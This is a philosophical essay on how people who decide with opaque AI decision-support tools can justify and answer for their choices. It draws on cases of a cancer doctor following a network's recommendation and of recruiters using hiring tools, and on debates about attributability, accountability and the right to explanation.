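# Answerability and the justification of decisions made with AI tools

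## What does it mean to answer for a decision made with an AI tool?

Answerability is the kind of responsibility that involves giving reasons for one's conduct. People expect it from anyone who makes serious decisions about others. A doctor should be able to tell a patient why she chose one treatment over another, and an employer should be able to tell an applicant why he turned them down. Giving such reasons is harder with decision-support tools, which are AI systems that recommend an option or supply a score or classification while a human makes the final decision. Hospitals, courts, banks and recruiters use these tools, and the people who act on the results often do not know what criteria produced them.

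Suppose a doctor has to choose between two drugs for a patient with advanced cancer. A program recommends the second drug. The doctor has no firm view of her own, so she prescribes it. The patient asks why, and she can say only that the system advised it. Her answer is honest, and as an account of how the decision came about it is correct. But the patient wanted to know what speaks for this drug in his case, and he still doesn't know. (Perhaps the program has an excellent record, in which case its advice counts for something. The doctor has not told him that either.)

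### Tools that recommend and tools that describe

*Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024), a paper on responsibility for decisions made with AI, discusses an existing neural network for choosing breast cancer therapies. Its developers trained it on the profiles of past patients and the therapies that physicians had chosen for them. For a new patient, the network assigns each possible therapy a probability, which a physician can read as the strength of a recommendation. Strictly, though, the network predicts what other physicians would do. Its output doesn't include their reasons, so it can't tell a doctor what makes the top-ranked therapy a good one.

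Zeiser calls tools that recommend an action prescriptive, because their output already answers the question "What should I do?" A treatment recommendation rests on assumptions about what the treatment is for, which means are acceptable, and how to weigh the likely benefit against the side effects. Descriptive tools leave more of this open. An image classifier that labels a mole "potentially cancerous" gives the doctor a probable fact, and she and the patient still have to decide whether to remove the mole, watch it or leave it alone. Risk scores in criminal justice work the same way, at least in principle. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend and leaves the judge to decide what to do.

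The distinction between describing and recommending is less firm than it looks. A judge in a hurry can treat a high score as an instruction to detain, and the score then functions as a recommendation even if the manual calls it a description. Descriptions also rest on value judgements about what matters and how much. Someone had to decide how suspicious a mole must look before the classifier flags it, and the right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to remove something harmless. Zeiser draws here on philosophers of science who have argued since the 1950s that weighing evidence usually involves such values. So a doctor who uses a descriptive tool makes the final choice herself, but the description she relies on already reflects other people's priorities.

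### Why many tools are opaque

A tool is opaque when its users cannot find out, or cannot understand, how it gets from inputs to outputs. Sometimes the cause is secrecy. The firm that sells the tool may treat its method as a trade secret, or the bank that runs it may choose not to find out why it rejected an applicant. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this "shallow opacity" and sees it mainly as a matter of power, since the people with the knowledge could share it. In other cases the user lacks the training to understand the tool. A doctor who has forgotten her statistics, for example, will not understand the formula even if the developer publishes all of it.

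Complexity is the hardest cause of opacity to remove. A neural network passes data through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the outputs are right. An engineer can print all of those numbers and still be unable to tell a doctor why a patient got a particular score. Müller uses "standard" or "black box" opacity for cases where even the experts do not know what the system does, and "deep opacity" for cases where they could not possibly find out.

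Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the tool, and the same tool can be clear to its programmer and opaque to the nurse. Müller cites the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who defines a process as opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Taken literally, this definition is very demanding, and would make most people's laptops opaque to them. Durán and Formanek, whom Müller also cites, narrowed it to the steps of a justification, so that a process is opaque to those who have no access to those steps and cannot survey them. That seems closer to what bothers the cancer patient, who has no interest in the network's arithmetic for its own sake. Müller points out that nobody expects complete transparency from human decision-makers either. People expect only as much justification as the stakes call for, which is a great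 deal in a courtroom and fairly little in most of daily life.

### Whose decision, who can justify it, who is to blame

If the drug turns out badly, the patient's family may ask who was responsible, and they could mean several things. Zeiser separates these with three questions. "Whose decision was it?" is about attributability, the kind of responsibility a person has for a decision that expresses her own values and commitments. "Who can justify it?" is about answerability. "Who is to blame?" is about accountability, which makes a person a fitting target of blame, praise or sanction. Often one person is the answer to all three, which is why people ordinarily just say "responsible".

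The contrast between attributability and accountability goes back to Gary Watson's "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), a reply to Susan Wolf. Wolf had criticised theories that hold people responsible for whatever comes from their "real self", roughly the values by which they govern what they want and do. She objected that a person's values can be the product of a traumatic childhood, and that tracing a bad action to such values establishes only a superficial kind of responsibility, which does not settle whether the person deserves blame.

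According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Watson replied that what he calls the self-disclosure view is not superficial, though it doesn't cover all of responsibility. On this view, conduct reveals a person's "fundamental evaluative orientation", which people care a great deal about in one another. Responsibility also involves accountability, which means demanding certain conduct from people and responding adversely when they fall short. Because adverse treatment can be unfair, holding someone accountable has its own conditions, for instance that she had control over what she did and knew what she was doing.

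*Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs* (Luvisotto, 2023) reconstructs the reasoning behind Watson's brief remarks on why intentional actions show what people value. To take something as a reason for acting is to find the action somehow worth doing. The ends people adopt reflect what they take to be conclusive reasons, and their intentional actions, if all goes well, reflect those ends. A doctor who picks a gentler drug over a more aggressive one normally shows how she weighs comfort against extra months of life. If she merely follows the program, the patient learns much less about her from the prescription.

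Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a full theory of responsibility needs three distinct conceptions of it, and he later developed the idea in a book, *Responsibility from the Margins*. According to Talbert's (2016) review of the same title, attributability in the book concerns the quality of a person's character, answerability the quality of her judgement, and accountability the quality of her regard for others. Shoemaker's test question for answerability is comparative: "Why did you F instead of not-F?" An answerable person must be able to see what counted in favour of the option she rejected as well as the one she took. This comparison is useful for decisions made with AI, because a patient who asks "why this drug?" usually means "why this one and not the other?", and a doctor might know something in favour of the drug she prescribed without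 knowing why it was chosen over the other.

The three questions can have different answers for the same decision. Watson's example, which Luvisotto retells, is a friend who betrays her ideals by taking a dull, secure job instead of a riskier and more rewarding one. The choice is attributable to her because it is hers and shows something about her, perhaps a lack of courage. But she isn't accountable for it, since she owes nobody compensation and nobody is entitled to demand that she choose differently. Zeiser gives a case of accountability without attributability, in which a manager takes the blame for a decision that an employee made. He also describes someone who relies on a black-box system and cannot justify the resulting decision, but is still accountable because she deserves blame for having been so careless.

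It is harder to find a clear case of attributability without answerability. Shoemaker proposes a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, though she judges him worthless. He thinks that her care expresses who she is but that she has no reasons to give for it. Smith (2012), replying to Shoemaker in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, doubts that the mother lacks reasons, since she and her son have a history together. Smith holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility.

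### Reasons, explanations and justifications

Giving reasons can mean giving either of two kinds of reason that philosophers distinguish, normative and motivating. A normative reason is, in Thomas Scanlon's standard phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in some way. A motivating reason is a consideration on which someone in fact acted. In an example from a review of Scanlon's work in The New York Review of Books, a driver turns the wheel to avoid hitting a pedestrian in the road. The pedestrian's presence is a normative reason to turn the wheel whether or not the driver does so. If the driver notices the pedestrian and turns for that reason, it is his motivating reason as well.

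Derek Parfit points out that we can have either kind of reason, normative or motivating, without the other. If the driver never sees the pedestrian, he has a normative reason to turn that does not move him. If he swerves to avoid what is only a shadow, his motivating reason is not a good reason, because nobody is there. If he turns in time to miss the pedestrian, but only because he wants to frighten his passenger, there was a good reason to turn, but he did not turn for that reason.

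The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) reports Jonathan Dancy's view that the labels "good reason" and "moving reason" only mark which question is under discussion, rather than naming two sorts of thing. We can ask whether the pedestrian's presence favoured turning the wheel, and whether it moved the driver to do so. In ordinary cases where things go well, the answer to both is yes.

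Some explanations mention no reason of either kind. Suppose the driver sneezed and his arm jerked. The sneeze explains why the car swerved, but the driver did not act on it and it did not count in favour of anything. An explanation is an account of why something happened, while a justification is an account of why it was right or acceptable, and so has to give normative reasons. Because these reasons can conflict, a justification usually has to address the reasons against the action too. For example, a cyclist alongside the car would be a reason not to swerve, so a driver who mentioned only the pedestrian would be giving an incomplete justification.

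A "why" question can be a request for an explanation or for a justification, and people mostly rely on context to tell which. Smith's example is "Why are you so short?", which could be a request for an explanation but makes no sense as a demand for justification, because height does not reflect anyone's judgement. When people ask why a decision was made, they normally want a justification. Müller notes that a causal story is not enough for someone who asks why their credit card application failed; they want a justification in terms of reasons. The doctor's reply to her patient, that the system advised it, explains her decision and probably states her motivating reason too. But it includes nothing about the patient, his tumour or the two drugs that would count in favour of the choice.

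Some feature of the tumour may well make the second drug the better one, and the network's ranking may reflect it even though the doctor doesn't know of it. Philosophers disagree about how to describe such cases. If the pedestrian were around a blind bend, where the driver could not know of him, some would say that his presence would still be a reason to turn the wheel, because reasons depend on the facts alone. Others, the perspectivists, hold that a fact bears on what someone ought to do only if she knows it or is in a position to know it. I doubt that the patient needs this dispute settled.

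 On either view the doctor cannot offer him a consideration that she does not have in sight.

### Being open to the question and being able to meet it

"Answerable" has two meanings. Smith uses it to mean open, in principle, to demands for justification. The demand only has to make sense. A person can be answerable for something even if nobody has the standing to demand a justification, and even if she never reflected on her reasons or can't remember them, as long as the thing reflects her judgement. Zeiser uses "answerability" to mean the ability to explain and justify one's conduct to others, and he wants decision-support tools to leave their users with that ability.

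The difference hardly matters for most decisions, because people who decide for themselves can usually say something about why, but it matters a great deal when they rely on an opaque tool. The doctor chose to prescribe the drug, and in doing so she judged that the recommendation was worth following, so the patient can properly ask her why. That makes her answerable in Smith's sense but not, or not yet, in Zeiser's. Her signature on the prescription establishes only that there is someone to ask. Conversely, a specialist who had no part in the decision and owes no one an account of it might be able to explain exactly why the second drug suits this patient.

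## What should the person deciding be able to justify, and why?

A patient can ask the doctor who signed his prescription to defend it, whether or not she can. Zeiser thinks a good decision-support tool must let its user decide by her own goals and values, in a way that lets her defend the decision with normative reasons. This requirement covers both attributability and answerability.

Someone can understand how a tool works and still be unable to justify a decision based on it. If a recruiter knew every criterion that a ranking tool applies but thought half of them foolish, she could explain the ranking without being able to justify it.

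### Susan and the ranking

Zeiser's main example is Susan, a recruiter at a large company with many applications and one job to offer. If she read them all herself, she would judge by what she looks for in a candidate. She aims for gender balance and diversity, though she sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first. She likes signs of a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. She makes these judgements on the company's behalf, but they are still hers. Zeiser thinks they make the hiring decision hers too, and that without them she would only be its "friendly face".

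Susan is short of time, so she uses a tool that ranks the applicants by useful skills and recommends the promising ones. She has a good general idea of how it works, but she doesn't know how it weighs work experience against education or other skills, or how a commitment to gender balance and diversity affects the ranking. She can't easily change any of this either. Suppose she hires the top candidate, and a runner-up with ten more years in the trade asks why he wasn't chosen. Susan has both CVs, so she can say something about the winner's merits. But she can't say whether the runner-up lost because the tool gives little weight to long experience, and she has never decided whether it should.

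Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. It occurs when a tool presupposes values that significantly influence the decision and the person deciding has not endorsed them as her own. There is no gap if the odd value the tool places on hobbies never affects who gets the job, or if Susan has looked at the weight it gives to experience and agrees with it.

Zeiser argues that a responsibility gap can exist even when the tool makes no mistakes. The argument uses a distinction from Baum and colleagues between disagreements about the facts and disagreements about how to weigh them. If the software reads ten years of experience as one, Susan can correct it. If it reads every CV correctly but gives experience less weight than she would, she has no error to find, yet her decision reflects priorities she doesn't hold. Most writing on responsibility for AI advice has been about errors and who should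 take the blame for them.

### Why a lucky match is not enough

Suppose the tool happens to weigh everything exactly as Susan would, so she hires the person she would have picked after a week of reading. Zeiser says this "incidental alignment" isn't enough, and that the decision expresses her agency only if she had insight into what the tool treats as valuable.

He supports this with an idea about implicit bias from the philosopher Robin Zheng. Biased behaviour is clearly attributable to people who would endorse the bias's influence on their behaviour if they found out about it, but not necessarily to people who would be appalled. The comparison is limited, though, because in the lucky case Susan would endorse the tool's weights if someone showed them to her, so by Zheng's test the decision already looks like hers.

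A better argument for Zeiser's stricter condition is that Susan's values don't affect her decision. If the vendor had changed the weights last month, she would have followed the new ranking just as readily. If she has seen the weights and agreed with them, a change she disliked would at least give her a reason to object.

Nobody knows everything about the tools they use, so Zeiser suggests that attributability comes in degrees. How far a decision is attributable to Susan depends on how many value-judgements she unknowingly hands over and on how well her values match those built into the tool, though a match alone can't close the gap in attributability. If she knows that the tool favours specialist skills but not by how much, the decision is more hers than if she knows nothing. Some of this dependence is ordinary. A doctor who relies on published trials also adopts other people's views about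 what to measure and how sure to be. Zeiser thinks that machine learning may be worse, because its designers make many value-laden choices by intuition and don't always write them down.

He proposes three remedies. The tool can show its user the value-judgements in it so that she can endorse them, it can let her adjust them, or it can only describe and leave the value-judgements to her. If Susan looks at the weights and disagrees with them, she can't endorse them, and she needs settings she can change or another tool. A tool that only describes gives less protection than it seems to, because descriptions also rest on value-judgements. How well explanations and settings work in practice is a separate question.

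Zeiser calls answerability "doubly desirable". It lets the user justify her decision to herself and others, and it gives an "epistemic guarantee" that the decision is attributable to her, because she could not defend it without insight into the values behind it. This guarantee is questionable, since people can defend a decision with reasons that played no part in making it. But being able to justify a decision would be worthwhile even without the guarantee. Zeiser says little about whom Susan owes a justification, even though that affects what she has to be able to say.

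### What she owes herself

Susan might want reasons for her own sake. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do very well. Another person makes all the same choices but understands why they were right. Lazar thinks the first person is less self-determining, because running one's own life includes understanding and endorsing what one does.

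A hiring tool may be far more reliable than an astrologer. If it is, Susan's good hires are not just luck, and a good record would give her a reason to expect more of them. But someone had to decide what counts as a good hire before anyone could measure that record, and that part of the decision was supposed to be Susan's.

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that handing over serious decisions also degrades the dignity of the people who hand them over. She worries that they gradually lose their capacity for judgement, along with what the philosopher John Dewey called a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. In her example from law, a judge who has to apply a punishment to the person in front of him has an occasion to ask whether the punishment is right at all, but he may not ask if a machine supplies the sentence. This is partly a prediction about how people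 will change, and Susienka argues for it by analogy with Dewey's account of citizens who feel shut out of politics. Her argument gives judges a reason to keep practising judgement, but it doesn't show that they need to be able to justify every decision they make with a tool's help.

### What she owes the candidate

The runner-up has a more obvious claim to reasons, and *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) gives the fullest argument for it. One of its cases is IMPACT, a model that the Washington, D.C. school system introduced in 2009 to identify poor teachers. The model was complex and proprietary. Some teachers lost their jobs partly because of it and could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

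Vredenburgh argues that people have a strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to those making decisions about them and to pursue those interests within an institution's rules. Informed self-advocacy includes being able to have a say in the rules, plan to meet them, and challenge mistakes and unfairness. The interest is especially strong in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as the courts, the welfare system and the labour market. On her account, people have a right to explanation if explanations are necessary to protect this interest and don't burden decision-makers too much.

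Different parts of self-advocacy require different information. To do better next time, the runner-up needs causal information about what tends to produce a good result, and he needs to know the rules that reward it. To contest the decision, he needs a normative explanation of why the employer considers those rules appropriate. Secret criteria also make the competition less fair, because candidates with a friend in the company know what to put on their CVs and the others have to guess.

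Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to show why evidence of unfairness is not enough. In 2012 and 2013 Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. The employers all used personality tests, and they all rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. What the friend told him was enough to start a challenge, even though nobody had explained the rejections. But Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that she lost a job because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer used the score to judge her trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure of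 it. She needs to know why the employer thought the score was relevant before she can see what is wrong with using it.

Vredenburgh says that Behm's case does not show that employers must explain all or most of their decisions. She wants stricter requirements where an institution imposes harms or withholds something people are entitled to. Where it distributes benefits such as jobs, and any one refusal matters less, it may be enough that all the candidates are equally well placed to understand the criteria. She also thinks that people can usually hold an institution to account without knowing the motives behind a particular decision. For example, an algorithm the Australian government used to detect welfare overpayments spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, which led to mistaken debt notices for people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners publicised the method,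 people could contest their notices without a detailed explanation of how each one was produced.

Vredenburgh's conclusion therefore falls short of Zeiser's requirement. Vredenburgh defends a right to an account of the relevant rules, with help from free experts who can explain them. The company could meet it by publishing its criteria and paying an adviser to discuss them with candidates, while Susan remained as ignorant as before. The argument shows that someone should be able to give the runner-up reasons, but not that it has to be the person who turned him down.

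*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) comes closer to that conclusion. It argues that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about, which concern both what they believe and what they do, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. If Susan owed the runner-up proper consideration of his application and never gave it, a well-written list of criteria from the personnel department would not make up for that.

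Susienka's argument also concerns the person deciding, specifically in high-stakes decisions within existing relationships, such as a doctor's with a patient or a judge's with a defendant. She says the people affected are due recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect owed to anyone simply as a human moral agent. To give them that respect, she argues, somebody must "bear the moral weight" of the decision by endorsing it for this particular person while appreciating what it will do to that person's life. A doctor who only reports a program's output doesn't meet this standard, even if the output is correct and every expert would agree with it.

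Susienka argues in part that the AI judges people by statistics about others, and she says that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". That is too strong, because doctors without any software choose treatments by how similar patients have fared, and their patients would be worse off if they stopped. But it seems right that a patient wants his doctor to look at him as well as at the statistics.

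Even so, someone can show recognition respect without having reasons for the decision. Suppose the doctor from the cancer ward knows her patient well, has thought hard about what the treatment will put him through, and accepts the program's advice. She may be bearing the moral weight of the decision, but she still can't tell him why the second drug is better than the first. One could reply that she hasn't endorsed the choice for him if she doesn't know whether it trades his comfort for extra months of life. But this reply relies on Zeiser's idea that endorsing a choice requires seeing the value-judgements behind it, and recognition respect doesn't obviously require that.

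### What officials owe the public

When a judge or welfare officer makes the decision, people other than the one affected also have a stake in the reasons. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape the prospects, options and attitudes of people who cannot do the same in return, and he argues that AI concentrates it. Before COMPAS, one person could influence bail decisions in many American jurisdictions at once only through the proper legal channels. The head of the company that made COMPAS could influence them by telling the engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness.

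In Lazar's view, whether such power is acceptable depends on what it is used for, how it is used, and whether those using it have the right to. Under what he calls the publicity requirement, reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. He imagines a town that appoints a hundred special litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of it. One of them orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. Even if the constable is genuine, you have no way to establish that, and Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey.

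Lazar concludes from this that officials owe explanations primarily to the political community and only secondarily to the person affected, which reverses the usual view. They therefore need to be able to explain their decisions if called on, rather than attach an explanation to each one, and it is often enough to explain the decision system as a whole. The public needs to know which rules and what evidence the system uses, whether it treats like cases alike, how easily a small change in the data would reverse a result, and who is accountable for it. Lazar doesn't think this requires a technical account of the model. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which builds on his work, doesn't insist on technical details either. It treats opacity as a defect of legitimacy but accepts "credible substitutes" where people can't access the reasons themselves.

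Lazar asks for more than Zeiser does in one respect, because he thinks the public is entitled to know how an official actually reached a decision. If a judge found excellent reasons for a sentence after the fact, he would have justified it, but the public still wouldn't know whether he had weighed the case or copied the score. Lazar also describes a public version of Susan's problem. Officials act in the community's name, so when they act on certain values, they imply that the community holds them. If those values are hidden in a model, the community has no chance to object.

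### Whether there are such reasons to give

All these arguments assume that somebody can find out the reasons for a decision. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts this. She accepts that people have good motives for wanting automated decisions explained. They want to check the decisions for fairness, keep some control over their own lives, and see whether the systems harm society. She asks what kind of explanation would serve those aims.

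The person deciding should be able to name a factor that made a difference, so that the decision would have gone the other way without it, and to explain why that factor counts. Suppose a bank refuses Taylor a mortgage and tells her that her lack of a long loan history made the difference. That may be all she needs if she only wants to improve her chances. If she wants to know whether the bank treated her fairly, she also has to ask why loan history counts. It may be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it may merely go along with being well off, in which case the bank is favouring people who already have money. Loan history made the difference in both cases, so only the reason for using it shows whether she has a complaint.

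Taylor sees several obstacles to getting that reason. In complex systems, it may be impossible to reliably identify even the factors that made a difference to the decision. Asking a machine for its reasons may also make no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained. The company behind the system does have reasons, but it often keeps them secret, and forcing it to disclose them would mean far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. She concludes that the case for a right to explanation faces serious problems, and recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough reason to act, however it reached its decisions. She admits that nobody has yet shown how well this approach would serve all the original aims.

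The comparison with the cloud is weaker when a human makes the final decision, because the runner-up is asking Susan, who is a person and can have reasons. But Taylor's other obstacle remains. If no one can find out why the tool ranked the runner-up second, Susan can't tell him. The company could check outcomes to find out whether its tool keeps rejecting older applicants, but the runner-up still wouldn't learn what counted against him.

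Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further than Taylor. They argue that people have no right to most kinds of explanation, because the explanation would be unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or a worse way of getting what people want from it. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

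Vredenburgh responds to opacity partly by noting that a simplified model can often describe the general rules a complex one follows, and that experts can help people use the description. Where that fails, she argues that the right to explanation rules out the opaque procedure if the stakes are high, the institution is imposing harms or withholding entitlements, and people have no opportunity to learn how to comply with the rules. So if Taylor and Vredenburgh agree that a system will never yield reasons, Taylor will see this as an argument against demanding reasons, while Vredenburgh may see it as an argument against using the system. Her conclusion is easier to accept when a clearer tool would do the job nearly as well, or when people managed tolerably without any such tool.

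### Decisions that need less

Zeiser says that whether an attributability gap is a problem depends on how important individual agency is for the task, and he leaves it to others to work out for which tasks it matters. Where people mainly want someone to be liable if things go wrong, he suggests that "blank check responsibility", in which a person agrees in advance to take the blame, might be enough. A warehouse manager who lets software decide what to reorder probably needs nothing more. Susienka also concedes that a defendant from a group that judges have long treated unfairly might prefer an AI, and she wouldn't forbid it.

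Medicine is the hardest case for the view that people must be able to give reasons for their decisions. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better, even if no one knows why, over a less effective one that makes sense. Lazar accepts this, but attributes it to three features of medicine: researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to get better. He points out that these features are often missing when someone exercises power over other people. For example, no trial could show whether a defendant whom the judge kept in jail would have offended if released.

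Hiring is more like the courtroom than the clinic in this respect. Susan's company will see how the person it hires performs but will never find out how the runner-up would have done. The runner-up also has no particular reason to trust the company, since it wants the best employee it can get and he wants the job.

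## What is missing when the tool's criteria are not understood?

A tool may rank a candidate low for a bad reason, and the person who turns her down may not know this. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) use a case like this to argue that it is often wrong to blame someone for following an unexplained recommendation.

Their subject is accountability, and they give two reasons for wanting it. People who risk blame have an incentive to be careful, and a person who has been wronged should be able to demand an apology or amends from someone. Having nobody to blame is different for the victim of a natural disaster, because no human contributed to what happened to her. Most of their argument, though, is about what the decision-maker needs to know, which matters for giving reasons as well as for blame.

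### What Herbert knows he is doing

Herbert is a human resources manager who has to fill an important management position. April, a Black woman, applies. If Herbert rejected her because of her race and gender, he would plainly be to blame. But suppose his company uses a decision-support tool that is biased against Black women and therefore recommends excluding April. The tool is accredited, so Herbert has good reason to believe it is unbiased, and he follows its recommendation.

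According to Baum and colleagues, Herbert is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, even though he did only one thing. They rely on an idea from the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson that a single action can have several descriptions. For example, someone who flips a switch may also be turning on the light and, through circumstances she could not have foreseen, electrocuting her neighbour. She is responsible for flipping the switch but not for electrocuting her neighbour.

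The principle behind this is the epistemic condition on moral responsibility. In the version used here, a person is morally responsible for an action or decision only if she has sufficient epistemic access to it, which means at least that she is in a position to know it under the relevant descriptions. Which descriptions are relevant depends partly on her role. Herbert's job is to choose between applicants, so "discriminating against April" is clearly a relevant description of his decision, but he is in no position to know that it applies.

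The condition is much older than AI. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If he thought the button was a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him. It seems less wrong if there was a warning sign above the button and he didn't bother to read it, because then his ignorance is his own fault. The accreditation is in Herbert's story to show that his ignorance isn't due to carelessness.

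Herbert's excuse is weaker if he realises how little he knows. If John had known that the buttons controlled machines with people on them, and had pressed one at random, he would have been reckless even without knowing whom he might hurt. A recruiter who has read about biased hiring tools is in a similar position, even if his tool is accredited, because accreditation reduces the risk of bias without removing it. But Herbert would then be blameworthy for taking a chance with April's application, which is a less serious charge than discrimination.

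Many philosophers also deny that people must be aware of what they are doing to be directly responsible for it. Some think the capacity to become aware is enough. That view gives little reason to hold Herbert directly responsible, because he could not have discovered the bias by studying the recommendation, however long he spent on it.

If an explanation showed Herbert that April's race had lowered her ranking, he could know that rejecting her on that basis was discrimination. More likely, the bias would work through proxies, such as her college, hobbies and zip code. He might then recognise a historically Black college or a mainly Black neighbourhood, and check how the tool had ranked similar candidates. Baum and colleagues admit that this might leave him with only a suspicion, and that he might miss the clues if nobody had told him that tools can discriminate in this way.

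On their account, the explanation makes Herbert a proper target of blame if he goes ahead. The greater benefit is surely that he might decide not to, since April would rather stay in the running than have someone to be angry with.

### When Herbert and the tool disagree

In the second version of the story, Herbert has a view of his own. At the end of a long selection procedure, the tool recommends keeping three candidates. April is in its top ten but isn't one of the three. Herbert has already gone through those ten applications and put April in his top three because she has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and some work experience abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive, so he could reasonably change his mind if a reliable source disagreed. A watchdog he trusts has found the tool reliable, but he knows that such systems can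 have hidden bugs or biases.

Herbert has no way of telling whether he or the tool is right. The tool may have gone wrong because of a bug or a bias against women of colour, or it may be using information that he doesn't have or a pattern that he has missed. Baum and colleagues suggest, as one possible pattern, that people with April's particular combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Each strength alone would be a reason to hire her, but together they count against her.

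Baum and colleagues conclude that his decision will be arbitrary whatever he does. If he drops April he may be wronging her, and if he keeps her he may be harming the company. The difficulty doesn't depend on his having good intentions. If he secretly wanted to damage the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he wouldn't know whether to keep April or drop her either. He can choose, but he can't direct his choice towards what he wants. (They concede that a known track record would help in some cases, though in hiring it is hard to establish one.)

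Their reply to the objection that such disagreements are rare is a dilemma. If the tool agrees with Herbert, or if his own reasons are conclusive, the recommendation is pointless, because he would have done the same without it. If the tool disagrees and his reasons are not conclusive, the recommendation could improve his decision, but without an explanation he can't tell whether to follow it. He then lacks the access to his own decision that responsibility requires.

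Both halves of the dilemma are a little too strong. The tool's agreement can be useful, since a second opinion can give Herbert the confidence to stop deliberating and start interviewing. An unexplained disagreement can be useful too, because it gives him a reason to reread April's application. If he finds that he mistook a two-month internship for two years of employment, he can correct his ranking without learning how the tool reached its own. He is stuck only if he rereads everything, finds no mistake and still doesn't know what to make of the tool's list. That problem is narrower than the one Baum and colleagues describe, but more rereading won't solve it.

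They mention another possibility in a footnote, and it may be the most troubling. A tool's recommendation can be the best one given its data even when the user knows something that, combined with those data, would show it to be terrible. Suppose the pattern about early leavers is real, and April has told Herbert that she has just bought a house nearby and wants to stay for good. That answers the objection to her, but Herbert doesn't know what the objection was, so he has no reason to think that the house matters.

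Schmidt, one of the four philosophers behind the Herbert case, has since made a stronger claim about medicine. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue that when the stakes are high, a doctor who relies on an opaque system doesn't gain knowledge from it, even if she has evidence that it is reliable. They assume that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is "safe", meaning roughly that it couldn't easily have been false. Even if they are right, a doctor can often decide well without knowledge, as when she treats a patient for what is probably wrong with him. But she then needs to know how probable that diagnosis is and what she would be risking.

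### Disagreements about facts and about reasons

To resolve the disagreement between his judgment and the tool's output, Herbert would have to find out what it was about. Zeiser takes the distinction between disagreeing about the facts and disagreeing about how to weigh them from Baum and colleagues. In their terminology, a disagreement about facts can concern whether something is true or how certain it is.

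A disagreement of relation can be about more than weight. Herbert and the tool may also differ over whether a fact is a reason at all, whether it favours April or counts against her, or whether it changes the force of some other reason. (A tool's "reasons", in this sense, are just the pieces of information that influenced its output. Baum and colleagues don't claim that it reflects on them.)

They illustrate this with an example in which April got into Yale after her mother bribed the school, and both Herbert and the tool have this information. In the tool's ranking, the bribe cancels the advantage of having studied at Yale and also counts against April as a sign of poor integrity. Herbert, who has low moral character in this example, also thinks that Yale no longer counts in her favour. But he thinks that a rich, well-connected family could be useful to the company, so he sees the bribe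 as a reason to hire her. His judgement therefore differs from the tool's ranking even though both use the same facts and discount Yale. If Herbert learned how the tool treated the bribe, he would know what he was deciding. He might then overrule the tool for ignoring the value of good connections, or realise that he ought to care more about the bribery.

The two kinds of disagreement are sometimes mixed. Baum and colleagues treat the pattern about early leavers as a disagreement of relation, because it turns reasons for hiring April into a reason against hiring her. But it depends on a factual claim, that people like her leave early, and on a value-judgement about how much that matters. Herbert might accept the claim and still prefer two excellent years from April to ten ordinary ones from someone else. If he has only a list without her name on it, he doesn't know whether to check the company's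 records or think harder about what the company wants.

### From blame to giving reasons

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks what the Herbert case means for the other kinds of responsibility. In his version, April complains that Herbert rejected her because of her ethnicity, and a panel investigates. If Herbert had ranked the candidates himself, the panel could ask him to explain the ranking. But if he used an opaque tool, he can explain why he followed it, but not why it ranked April as it did. Kozlovski says Herbert "effectively becomes a messenger delivering the system's verdict". He thinks the discrimination isn't attributable to Herbert either, and that it would be unfair to call him a racist for it, since it didn't come from any value he holds.

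April can still demand reasons from Herbert, even though he can't meet that demand. He could tell her that the tool is accredited, but she wanted to know what was wrong with her application.

Extending the problem from blame to answerability makes it much wider, because blame requires that somebody has done something wrong. Suppose the tool is unbiased and ranked April low because of a real weakness in her application. Herbert is then not to blame for anything, but he still can't tell her what the weakness was. He can only pass on the tool's result, whether that result is fair or discriminatory. His ignorance may excuse him from blame, but it doesn't answer April's question, and it is part of what she is complaining about.

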